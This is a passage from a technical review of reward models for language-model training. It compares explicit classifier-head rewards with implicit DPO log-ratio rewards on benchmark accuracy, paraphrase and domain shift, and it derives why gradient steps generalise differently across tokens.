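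| Training set (Gemma-2B on Arena and on UltraFeedback) | Explicit | 56.3 and 69.4 | 13.1 |

The first three rows are overall scores from RewardBench. The last row comes from matched runs by Lin and colleagues on RewardBench's four new sections, and the Skywork scores come from its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Overall scores can also hide larger differences in individual sections. The two Zephyr models in the first row differ by only 1.6 points overall but by 13 on Safety, because the developers had removed refusals from one version of the data.

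The successor benchmark has three rejected responses for each chosen one, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The leading models it lists are trained reward models and language models prompted to act as judges, so it doesn't extend the comparison with implicit rewards. But Malik and colleagues also trained many explicit reward models of their own, varying one ingredient at a time.

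The base model mattered most for mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat Llama-based ones ten times as large. The training data mattered in other areas. One collection of preference pairs helped with safety and staying on topic, another helped with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every base model. The number of training passes also had an effect. Developers usually train explicit reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best models in this experiment were trained for two.

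That last finding is relevant to the leaderboards because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, DPO models have usually trained for more than one pass and classifiers for only one. Developers also release most DPO models as chatbots and judge them by what they write, whereas they build classifiers to rank responses and can check them against RewardBench before release. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and the newer benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which suggests to them that some developers had, in effect, optimised for RewardBench.

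Even the Tülu 3 pair, which shares a base model, doesn't remove all of these differences, because Zhou and Li used both models as released and did not control how their developers had trained them. The 7-point gap they found is over twice the average that Lin and colleagues found under matched conditions, and we can't tell how much of the excess comes from the benchmark and how much from the training.

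A leaderboard is still useful for choosing a ready-made model to score responses when it doesn't matter why the model works. The most accurate ones are explicit reward models. A developer who already has a DPO model and its reference can use the log-ratio without further training, and on RewardBench's four new sections the best DPO models were about as accurate as many classifiers built to score responses.

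## Rephrased responses and new domains

Razin and colleagues tested new wording and new subjects separately, unlike the comparisons across whole datasets. After training on chat, the explicit model was more accurate on rephrased chat responses, while the implicit model was more accurate on mathematics and code. The result for mathematics and code depends heavily on one set of mathematics pairs, in which correct and incorrect solutions also differ in length and format.

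### Paraphrases of "yes" and "no"

The simplest experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which asks a language model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, then randomly assigned one of each to every prompt, always labelling the agreeing reply as chosen. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts and tested them on those prompts and 40 new ones, with both the original replies and paraphrases.

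| | Agreeing (chosen) | Disagreeing (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the four training replies | "A truthful reply is yes"; "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never"; "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| One of the two paraphrases | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward nope" |

With the original replies, both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly, even for new prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones. These are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Other learning rates and values of β gave the same pattern.

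A model that had learned nothing about the new wording would have scored about 50%. These models scored 2%, so they almost always ranked the disagreeing paraphrase above the agreeing one. Training on one way of saying yes had made another way of saying yes score lower than a no. The gradient analysis in the next section shows how a training update can have this effect.

The choice of replies may also have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training replies. Training lowers the probability of "My" as the first word after these prompts, which alone would lower the implicit score of both agreeing paraphrases. No training reply begins with "I", the first word of both disagreeing paraphrases. If this explains the result, the implicit models were still relying on a superficial word cue, as Razin and colleagues claim, but other paraphrases might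 have given an accuracy closer to 50%. The test has only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so the close agreement across models and seeds doesn't show how results would vary with the wording.

The explicit models had an easy task. Before any reward training, Razin and colleagues computed the direction in the models' hidden representations that separates the chosen from the rejected training replies by the widest margin. That direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them for the others. The original language models therefore represented the difference between agreeing and disagreeing in much the same way regardless of wording, and the linear head only had to learn to use it. The difference between a good and a mediocre chat answer is probably less clear.

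### Chat responses in new words

The main study used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, with three seeds, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They updated all the parameters over five passes through the data, using the same learning rate for both types and β = 0.01 for the implicit model. By the end, both types ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly.

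For the paraphrased test set, the group told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning of each response but reuse as few of its words as possible. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 faithful. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 and flagged nine as doubtful, so paraphrasing errors can explain little of the results below.

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on each test set. The last column counts the explicit model's wins, ties and losses in the 18 matched comparisons, where a tie means the two accuracies were within one percentage point.

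| Test set | Kind of test | Explicit | Implicit | Won / tied / lost by explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level shift | 68.7 | 57.9 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | Token-level shift | 64.5 | 61.6 | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | Token-level shift | 66.2 | 61.2 | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | Domain shift | 51.3 | 73.7 | 4 / 0 / 14 |
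| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 59.4 | 59.3 | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| RewardBench code | Domain shift | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 / 5 / 13 |

On the three reworded test sets together, the explicit models averaged 66.5% and the implicit models 60.2%.

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a lead of three pairs is enough to count as a win. An accuracy of around 65% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of pairs alone. Averaging over models and seeds doesn't remove this error, because every run used the same pairs. The 3-point gap in French is therefore weak evidence, but the gaps of about 11 points on the original and paraphrased responses are too large and consistent for chance to explain.

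The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model on paraphrased responses, but nearly all of that gap was already present on the original responses. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit model's by 6.7. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit model's by only about 3.

These figures partly reflect the implicit model's starting accuracy, which was closer to 50% and so had less room to fall. To allow for this, we can measure the loss as a share of each model's original margin over guessing. Paraphrasing then removed about a quarter of the explicit model's margin and nearly half of the implicit model's, as we would expect if the implicit model depended more on particular words. But translation removed around 40% of the explicit model's margin and just over 20% of the implicit model's. This is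 hard to reconcile with a simple version of that explanation, because translation keeps even fewer of the original words.

One possible reason is that translations keep features that paraphrases change. A translated answer usually keeps the original's sentence order, names, numbers and list markers, so a model that relied on those features could do relatively well on translations. Weaker representations of French and Spanish may also have hurt the explicit model. Razin and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

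They regard the in-distribution test as closer to a token-level shift, so they attribute its 11-point gap to wording as well. That is plausible, but it means the study has no test set on which wording stays the same. The gap could also reflect a general weakness of the implicit models on all chat data. The Persona results favour the wording explanation, since the implicit models there ranked the original replies perfectly, even for new prompts.

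### Mathematics and code after training on chat

On the three domain-shift test sets, the implicit models averaged 72.0% and the explicit models 62.1%. About three quarters of this gap comes from RewardBench mathematics. Without that set, the average gap is just under 4 points.

The explicit models scored 51.3% on RewardBench mathematics, barely better than guessing, but did better on RewardMATH and much better on code. Both mathematics sets use problems from the same collection of 500, called MATH500, yet the implicit model led by 22 points on one set and the two were level on the other. The difference must therefore come from the solutions rather than the subject matter.

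Lambert and colleagues describe RewardBench as having 447 mathematics pairs, each with a human-written reference answer and an incorrect solution from a language model. Kim, Kang and colleagues thought these pairs unreliable and introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). According to *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematical language models, they objected that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. RewardMATH therefore uses a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 alongside nine incorrect ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) notes that the incorrect solutions come from a pool of 14 models.

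The correct solutions in RewardBench also have consistently fewer steps than the incorrect ones. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) mentions this weakness when explaining why RewardMATH may be harder. A reward model could therefore do well on RewardBench mathematics just by preferring short solutions, while one that preferred long solutions would do badly.

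The implicit and explicit models might respond differently to the length of a solution. The log-ratio reward is a sum over tokens, so if preference training on chat slightly lowers the probability of most tokens in a mathematical solution, a longer solution accumulates a larger penalty and the implicit model will tend to score shorter ones higher. The explicit score is not summed over tokens, and if the annotators of the chat data favoured long, detailed answers, the explicit model may have learned to score such answers higher in mathematics too. Razin and colleagues report no test that controls for length, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would compare the models on correct and incorrect solutions of equal length.

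The solutions also differ in format. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that every correct solution in RewardBench mathematics puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the high scores on these pairs therefore come from recognising the format. Razin and colleagues didn't run the swap on their matched models, so we don't know whether the implicit models used this cue or whether the explicit models favoured the format of the incorrect solutions.

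The result on code is more convincing because the correct and faulty programs often differ in only a token or two, so length and layout can't explain much of it. The implicit model won 13 of the 18 comparisons and lost none.

The formula for the log-ratio suggests one explanation. A single wrong token directly changes one term of the sum, whereas an explicit model has to detect the change in a hidden representation at the end of the program. The sensitivity to individual tokens that hurts the implicit model on paraphrases could therefore help it find bugs. Again, the evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Razin and colleagues don't explain the implicit model's advantage in new domains, and they leave open whether it consistently outperforms the explicit one under any conditions.

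### Training on mathematics instead

In a second study, Razin and colleagues trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which changes the kind of test each dataset provides.

| Test set | Kind of test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 48.7 | 47.5 |
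| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Domain shift | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | Domain shift | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | Domain shift | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardBench code | Domain shift | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The gap of 47 points on RewardBench mathematics is the largest in either study. The origin of the correct solutions supports calling this a "token-level shift", although the two datasets differ in their incorrect solutions as well as their wording. RewardMATH has 483 problems and RewardBench has 447 pairs, so if each pair has its own problem, at least 430 of the 500 problems in MATH500 appear in both. The correct solutions in RewardMATH are rewritten, presumably from the human solutions that RewardBench uses. Many of the test pairs would then contain a solution that the reward models had seen in other words during training.

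That makes this a good test of whether a model can recognise a familiar solution after rewording, but a poor test of whether it can check mathematics. The in-distribution result has a similar limitation. Razin and colleagues drew 1,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs at random from 483 problems, each with a single correct solution, so most of the test pairs probably repeat a problem and its correct solution from the training set. This would help explain how such small models reached 97%, and it makes the tie between them uninformative. Both could have memorised the correct solutions, and only the explicit model could still recognise them in the original human wording.

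Answer format may also affect the explicit model's score. If the rewritten solutions in RewardMATH usually end in a box, the model could have learned to reward the box, which every correct solution in RewardBench also has. Part of its 98.8% would then come from this superficial cue. Running the trained models on the pairs with swapped formats would show how much.

On chat, both kinds of model scored below 50%, so neither had learned anything useful for chat from the mathematics pairs, and the explicit model's leads of 1 to 3 points mean little. Averaged over all five domain-shift sets, the explicit models scored 50.5% and the implicit ones 51.7%, but the implicit models led by 14 points on code, where they won 16 of 18 comparisons. Their advantage on code appeared after both kinds of training, unlike the one on RewardBench mathematics. However, both studies used the same source of code pairs,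 so the advantage may not extend to other programming tasks.

### Reward models that answer "Yes"

Razin and colleagues also trained a third kind of reward model, the explicit generative reward model, which uses the unembedding matrix instead of a linear head. The language model reads the prompt and the response, followed by a question asking whether the response is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". Like the log-ratio reward, this score is based on token probability, but the token is always the same, and the words of the response affect its probability only through the hidden representation.

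Generative reward models also use token probabilities, but they ranked every paraphrased pair correctly in the Persona test. This suggests that using token probabilities does not by itself explain the implicit model's trouble with rewording. The table compares the accuracy of all three kinds of reward model, in per cent.

| Training set | Test set | Explicit, linear head | Explicit, generative | Implicit |
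|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

In each row, the generative models were closer to the explicit models with a linear head than to the implicit models. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether the score uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens. This comparison is slightly less controlled than the one between explicit and implicit models, because the generative models were trained with a different loss. The generative models also did no better than chance on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat, so that failure isn't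 specific to a linear head.

The group checked several other possible causes, all with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback:

- The log-ratio reward depends on hidden representations from the middle of the response, which might mislead it. An explicit model whose head scored the average over all positions behaved much like the standard one.
- The reference model could also have been the cause. But an implicit model that used the plain log-probability of the response as its reward, in training as well as testing, still showed the same pattern. This doesn't conflict with the large losses that Lambert and colleagues saw when they left out the reference model, since their DPO models had trained with one.
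- Higher and lower learning rates, and higher and lower values of β, left the pattern unchanged.

These checks make it unlikely that the gap is due to one unlucky setting. However, they cover only one base model and only training on chat. Razin and colleagues also accept that the first check may not hold in tasks where the last token can reverse the meaning of everything before it. None of the checks varied the amount of training data.

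### Why the results differ from those of Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate in-distribution, and their explicit model never led by more than 3 points on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues, whose experiment differed in several ways, found a 10.6-point gap on data from the same source, and their explicit model was more accurate in every comparison.

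| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | About 340,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5×10⁻⁶ explicit, 1×10⁻⁶ implicit | 1×10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Base models | Three, 2 to 7 billion parameters | Six, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Basis for matching the two kinds | Best accuracy on held-out pairs | Near-perfect fit to the training pairs |

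The amount of data seems the most likely explanation. With 2,000 pairs, the explicit models reached 75.2%, close to the 77.5% that Gemma-2B reached with the full dataset. The implicit models reached 64.6%, about 10 points below the corresponding full-dataset result of 74.8%. These comparisons are rough, since the base models differ and Razin and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset and removed long examples. Still, they suggest that a few thousand pairs are enough for an explicit model to learn most of what it can from UltraFeedback, while an implicit model needs many more.

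That would also fit the account based on wording. A large dataset expresses the same preferences in many different words, so fewer of the words in a test response are new to the model. Training both kinds of model on increasing amounts of the same data would show whether the gap closes, but neither group did this.

Separate tuning probably explains less of the gap. When Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate and number of training passes for their explicit Gemma-7B model, its accuracy stayed between 80.0% and 81.4%. The implicit model's accuracy varied by under 3 points in a wider search. Settings may matter more with little data, but Razin and colleagues' checks did not remove the gap either.

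The way each group matched its models could also matter. The models in the second study ordered almost every training pair correctly but only 65% to 75% of the test pairs, so they had overfitted heavily. Requiring an equal fit is a fair way to compare how two models that have learned the same pairs treat new ones. However, developers normally stop training at the best held-out accuracy, and an implicit model that fits its last few training pairs by memorising their words might do better if training stopped earlier.

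The two groups' results also conflict on new domains. The Reasoning section of RewardBench consists of the same mathematics and code pairs and weights the two domains equally. If we average Razin and colleagues' two scores this way, the implicit models lead by 15 points after training on UltraFeedback. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, the explicit model led by 11 points after training on UltraFeedback.

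Their implicit model led on Reasoning only after training on Arena, by far the smallest of their three datasets. Across both groups' experiments, the implicit model did better on these pairs after the two smaller training runs, and the explicit model did better after the two larger ones. These four results come from different datasets and base models, so they can't establish that size is the cause. But they do show that training on chat doesn't reliably give implicit models an advantage on mathematics and code. The advantage may be limited to small training sets.

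### How far explicit models fall under rewording

The explicit models lost accuracy on paraphrases too, and much larger training sets haven't solved the problem. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. They tested seven leading reward models with trained heads and three language models that choose between two responses.

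Some alterations are natural noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors or automatic speech transcription. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text, and a few are deliberately misleading. One misleading alteration ends every line of the correct program with the comment "# bad" and every line of the faulty one with "# good". All the models, large and small, lost accuracy, and they often scored below chance. The misleading alterations generally reduced accuracy the most, but the natural ones also caused large drops. The explicit model that scored highest on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

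None of these models used a log-ratio reward, so the benchmark can't show whether log-ratio or explicit rewards are more robust. It does show that an explicit score depends on more than the meaning of a response. A linear head can only be as insensitive to wording as the hidden representation it takes as input, and rephrasing evidently changes that representation in ways that affect the score.

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the problem away. Starting from a Llama 3 model, they trained an explicit reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chat responses. Another language model paraphrased each response $y$ into a new version $\tilde{y}$, and the training loss penalised any difference between their scores:

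$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the rating and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The first term replaces the Bradley–Terry loss because this dataset has ratings for single responses. The next table compares the resulting model with one trained without the penalty. Accuracy on altered pairs is averaged over all the alterations, and the last two columns show how many points each model lost when the alteration was a paraphrase.

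| Section | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: penalty | Altered pairs: standard | Altered pairs: penalty | Paraphrase loss: standard | Paraphrase loss: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

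The penalty greatly reduced the damage from paraphrasing on Chat and Safety, but made almost no difference on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Oddly, it helped more consistently with alterations absent from training. On Chat Hard, for instance, the average loss from these alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings helped less.

The model with the penalty was less accurate on the original pairs in every section, by 2 to 6 points. On altered pairs, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate in three sections but 2 points less accurate on Safety. Its accuracy on Safety fell less when the pairs were altered only because it was lower on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped less on Safety because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety. But HelpSteer2 has none specifically about code or arithmetic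 either, and accuracy on Reasoning still improved.

The penalty was tested only on explicit models, but its formula doesn't require a linear head, so one could add the same term to DPO's loss, with the log-ratio reward as $r$. If implicit models rank chat responses less accurately mainly because the wording is unfamiliar, this training should help them more than it helps explicit models.

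## Why training moves the two rewards differently

A training step that corrects the ranking of one pair of responses also changes the scores of unseen responses. Razin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between implicit and explicit reward models to these side effects. In an explicit model, the change in an unseen response's score depends on how its hidden representation compares with those of the two training responses. In an implicit model, the change also depends on the specific tokens, so a response that means the same as the chosen one can have its score lowered because it uses different words.

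### The effect of one step on an unseen response

Suppose a reward model takes one step of gradient descent on a pair with prompt $x$, chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

$$\nabla \ell = -g\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 for a pair already in the right order by a wide margin. The step subtracts $\eta \nabla \ell$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the score of another response $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

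$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta g\,\big\langle \nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\; \nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle.$$

The unseen response's score rises if the parameter changes that would raise it overlap more with those that raise the chosen response's score than with those that raise the rejected response's score. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, which are tiny at the usual learning rates of around $10^{-6}$.

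This formula holds for any reward model, and the two designs differ only in the gradient $\nabla r$. To simplify this gradient, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed, so training adjusts only the linear head $u$ in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix $U$ in the implicit one. They justify this partly by noting that some explicit reward models have performed competitively with a frozen backbone. But their own experiments trained the whole network, so the simplification needs checking.

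### The explicit score follows the representation

The explicit score is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is just $h_{x,y}$. So the change in an unseen response's score is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

This is exact because the score is linear in $u$. The words of the responses enter the formula only through the three hidden representations, so a paraphrase gains nearly as much as the chosen response if the backbone represents the two almost identically.

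The formula doesn't guarantee that the head learns anything about quality. If the chosen and rejected representations differ mainly in something like length, the step raises the score of every response whose representation has a positive component in the direction from rejected to chosen.

### The implicit score also depends on the tokens

The log-ratio reward is a sum over the tokens of a response, so its gradient is a sum too. Consider a single token $v$ that follows some text $c$. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the unembedding matrix is

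$$\nabla_U \ln \pi(v\,|\,c) = \big(e_v - \pi(\cdot\,|\,c)\big)\,h_c^\top,$$

where $e_v$ is a vector with a 1 in the position for $v$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi(\cdot|c)$ is the vector of all next-token probabilities. To make $v$ more likely, a step adds a multiple of $h_c$ to the row of $U$ that belongs to $v$. It also subtracts a multiple of $h_c$ from every row, in proportion to how probable that row's token was.

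The general formula needs the inner product of two such gradients, one from the unseen response and one from a training response. That inner product splits into a factor for the tokens, called $\rho$, and a factor for the hidden representations. Adding up all the combinations gives

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\Big].$$

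Here $\bar y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of $\bar y$ before position $k$. The formula pairs each token of the unseen response with each token of both training responses, so it has 80,000 terms if all three responses are 200 tokens long. The coefficient $\beta$ is squared because it scales both the training gradient and the score.

For token $\bar y_k$ of the unseen response and token $v_l$ of a training response $v$, the coefficient is

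$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] \;-\; \pi(\bar y_k\,|\,x,v_{<l}) \;-\; \pi(v_l\,|\,\bar x,\bar y_{<k}) \;+\; \big\langle \pi(\cdot\,|\,\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot\,|\,x,v_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

If $v$ is the chosen response, its four terms have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. A token that becomes more likely in one context becomes more likely in similar contexts.
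- $-\,\pi(\bar y_k|x,v_{<l})$ is a penalty for competing with the training token in the training context. The step takes probability away from the alternatives to $v_l$, and takes most from the likeliest ones.
- $-\,\pi(v_l|\bar x,\bar y_{<k})$ is a penalty for competing with the training token in the new context. If $v_l$ was already plausible there, its gain comes partly at the expense of $\bar y_k$.
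- The last term measures how far the two next-token distributions overlap. The step also lowers other words that compete with $\bar y_k$ in the new context, which leaves more probability for $\bar y_k$.

When the two tokens are the same, $\rho$ is never negative, and the implicit model behaves much like the explicit one, with similar contexts raising the reward. When the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be as low as −2. It tends to be negative if each token is a plausible continuation in the other's context, which is typical of synonyms. A negative $\rho$ reverses the effect of similarity, so the more similar the contexts are, the more reward the unseen token loses. For the rejected response the signs are reversed, and synonyms of rejected words can gain reward.

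An earlier paper by some of the same researchers used almost the same formula to explain why DPO can lower the probability of the chosen responses. A later section covers this effect.

### Four possible answers to one question

A small example shows the effect without the double sum. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, with the model's probabilities shown in the table. In the training pair, "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. All four words follow the same prompt, so the overlap term is always $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.3$. For "sure" against "yes", $\rho = 0 - 0.3 - 0.4 + 0.3 = -0.4$.

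| Answer | Probability | $\rho$ against "yes" | $\rho$ against "no" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| sure (unseen) | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| never (unseen) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The last column subtracts the second $\rho$ from the first and omits a positive factor shared by all words. We can also get these numbers directly from the logits. The step raises the logit of "yes" by one unit, lowers the logit of "no" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. Since "yes" was more probable than "no", the probability-weighted average logit rises by $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, and softmax subtracts that amount from every log-probability.

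So "sure" loses exactly as much score as "never", even though "sure" means the same as the chosen answer. Their log-ratio rewards both start at zero and stay equal throughout training. The coefficients against "yes" penalise "sure" by 0.2 more than "never", but the same difference appears in the coefficients against "no" and cancels out.

The implicit model can still rank an unseen word against one that appeared in training. It now ranks "yes" above "never", and it ranks "sure" above "no" because the reward for "no" has fallen by more. It fails only when neither word in the pair appeared in training.

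Suppose an explicit model is trained on the same pair, and its backbone represents the prompt followed by "yes" as (1, 0), by "sure" as (0.9, 0.3), by "no" as (−1, 0) and by "never" as (−0.9, 0.3). The difference between the chosen and rejected representations is (2, 0). One step therefore raises the reward for "yes" by 2 and for "sure" by 1.8, and lowers it for "no" by 2 and for "never" by 1.8, again up to a common factor. The explicit model ranks the unseen pair correctly after this single step.

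The implicit model can't use this similarity, because it computes the probability of a one-word answer from the representation of the prompt alone. The word "sure" affects the score only through its own row of the unembedding matrix, and a training step on "yes" and "no" leaves that row unchanged.

### Theorem 2: unseen tokens stay tied

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a general result, Theorem 2 in their paper. It makes three main assumptions:

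- The hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- The training data are separable: some linear head and some unembedding matrix would order every training pair correctly.

The reference model is the one the implicit model starts from, and both models learn by gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate. The test set can be any finite collection of preference pairs whose one-token responses never appeared in training. Under these conditions, both models end up fitting the training pairs perfectly, with a loss that approaches zero. The implicit model's accuracy on the test set nevertheless stays at exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the representations look like. After enough training, the explicit model ranks correctly at least those test pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This is the vector

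$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair,}$$

or in other words the direction that separates chosen from rejected representations by the widest margin. In the example it is (0.5, 0), which gives "sure" a score of 0.45 and "never" −0.45.

**The implicit half of the proof.** The log-probability of a one-token response $y$ is $\langle U_y, h_x\rangle$ minus a normalising term that is the same for all responses to $x$, where $U_y$ is the row of $U$ for $y$. The normalising term cancels when we compare two responses, and with $U(0)$ for the matrix at the start of training, the difference between their rewards is

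$$\beta\,\big\langle U_{y^+} - U_{y^-},\, h_x\big\rangle - \beta\,\big\langle U_{y^+}(0) - U_{y^-}(0),\, h_x\big\rangle.$$

The training loss therefore depends only on the rows of tokens that occur as training responses. All other rows have zero gradient, so training doesn't change them. For two unseen tokens, the two halves of the expression are always equal, so the pair counts as a tie.

With a fixed backbone, training the explicit reward model's head is logistic regression on the vectors $h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the max-margin separator $u^*$. The head therefore eventually ranks correctly every pair that $u^*$ does.

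The implicit model's failure is unconditional, while the explicit model succeeds only if $u^*$, the direction learned from the training responses, also separates the unseen ones. If the representations are badly arranged, $u^*$ could rank fewer than half of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit model could then do worse than the implicit one, which ties. The Persona experiment was a favourable case because $u^*$ ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs correctly before any reward training.

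### New prompts with familiar responses

The implicit model does much better when the prompts are new but the responses are not. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, had analysed this case earlier, also with fixed representations and mostly with one-token responses. They followed the gap between the scores of two responses, $a$ and $b$, to a new prompt $\bar x$. When we subtract one response's change from the other's, all the probability terms in $\rho$ cancel, and a training step on $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the gap in proportion to

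$$\big\langle e_a - e_b,\; e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}\big\rangle \cdot \big\langle h_{\bar x}, h_x\big\rangle.$$

The right factor measures how similar the two prompts are, and the left factor depends on which words the pairs share. The left factor is 2 if $a$ and $b$ are the chosen and rejected training responses, −2 if the roles are swapped, and 0 if all four words are different. In the four-word example, the gap between "yes" and "no" grows by 2, the gap between "sure" and "no" by 1, and the gap between "sure" and "never" by 0, as the table shows. The implicit model can therefore generalise through the prompt representation when the responses are the same as in training, but it learns nothing about the order of entirely different responses, which is the case Theorem 2 covers.

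Im and Li based their setting on the Persona data, where each prompt is the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement. The chosen answer is "yes" if the statement fits a trait such as risk aversion, and "no" if it doesn't. They model the prompts' representations as pairs of clusters, one pair for each trait. Every prompt in a cluster has the same chosen and rejected answers. They prove that if the clusters are tight enough and different preferences don't interfere too much, DPO orders all the training pairs correctly after a finite amount of training. With high probability, it also orders most new pairs from the same clusters correctly.

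Interference matters because "yes" is the right answer to some prompts and the wrong answer to others. A training step on one kind of prompt pushes the model toward the wrong answer on the other kind, to the extent that their representations are similar. Im and Li found that in Llama 2 7B, the representations of statements about different traits shared a large component and were nearly orthogonal after subtracting that component.

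The theorem's numerical bound is much weaker than its qualitative conclusion. In its simplified form, with $K$ traits and $Q$ training prompts per cluster, the bound on the error rate is $2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$. Even for a single trait, this stays above 1 until $Q$ exceeds about five billion, so it guarantees nothing for smaller $Q$. (An appendix has a tighter version.) The experiments are more informative. Im and Li trained all the parameters of a Llama 2 model with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. As their analysis had predicted, the score gap between the right and the wrong answer grew more slowly when there were more traits, on both the training statements and new ones.

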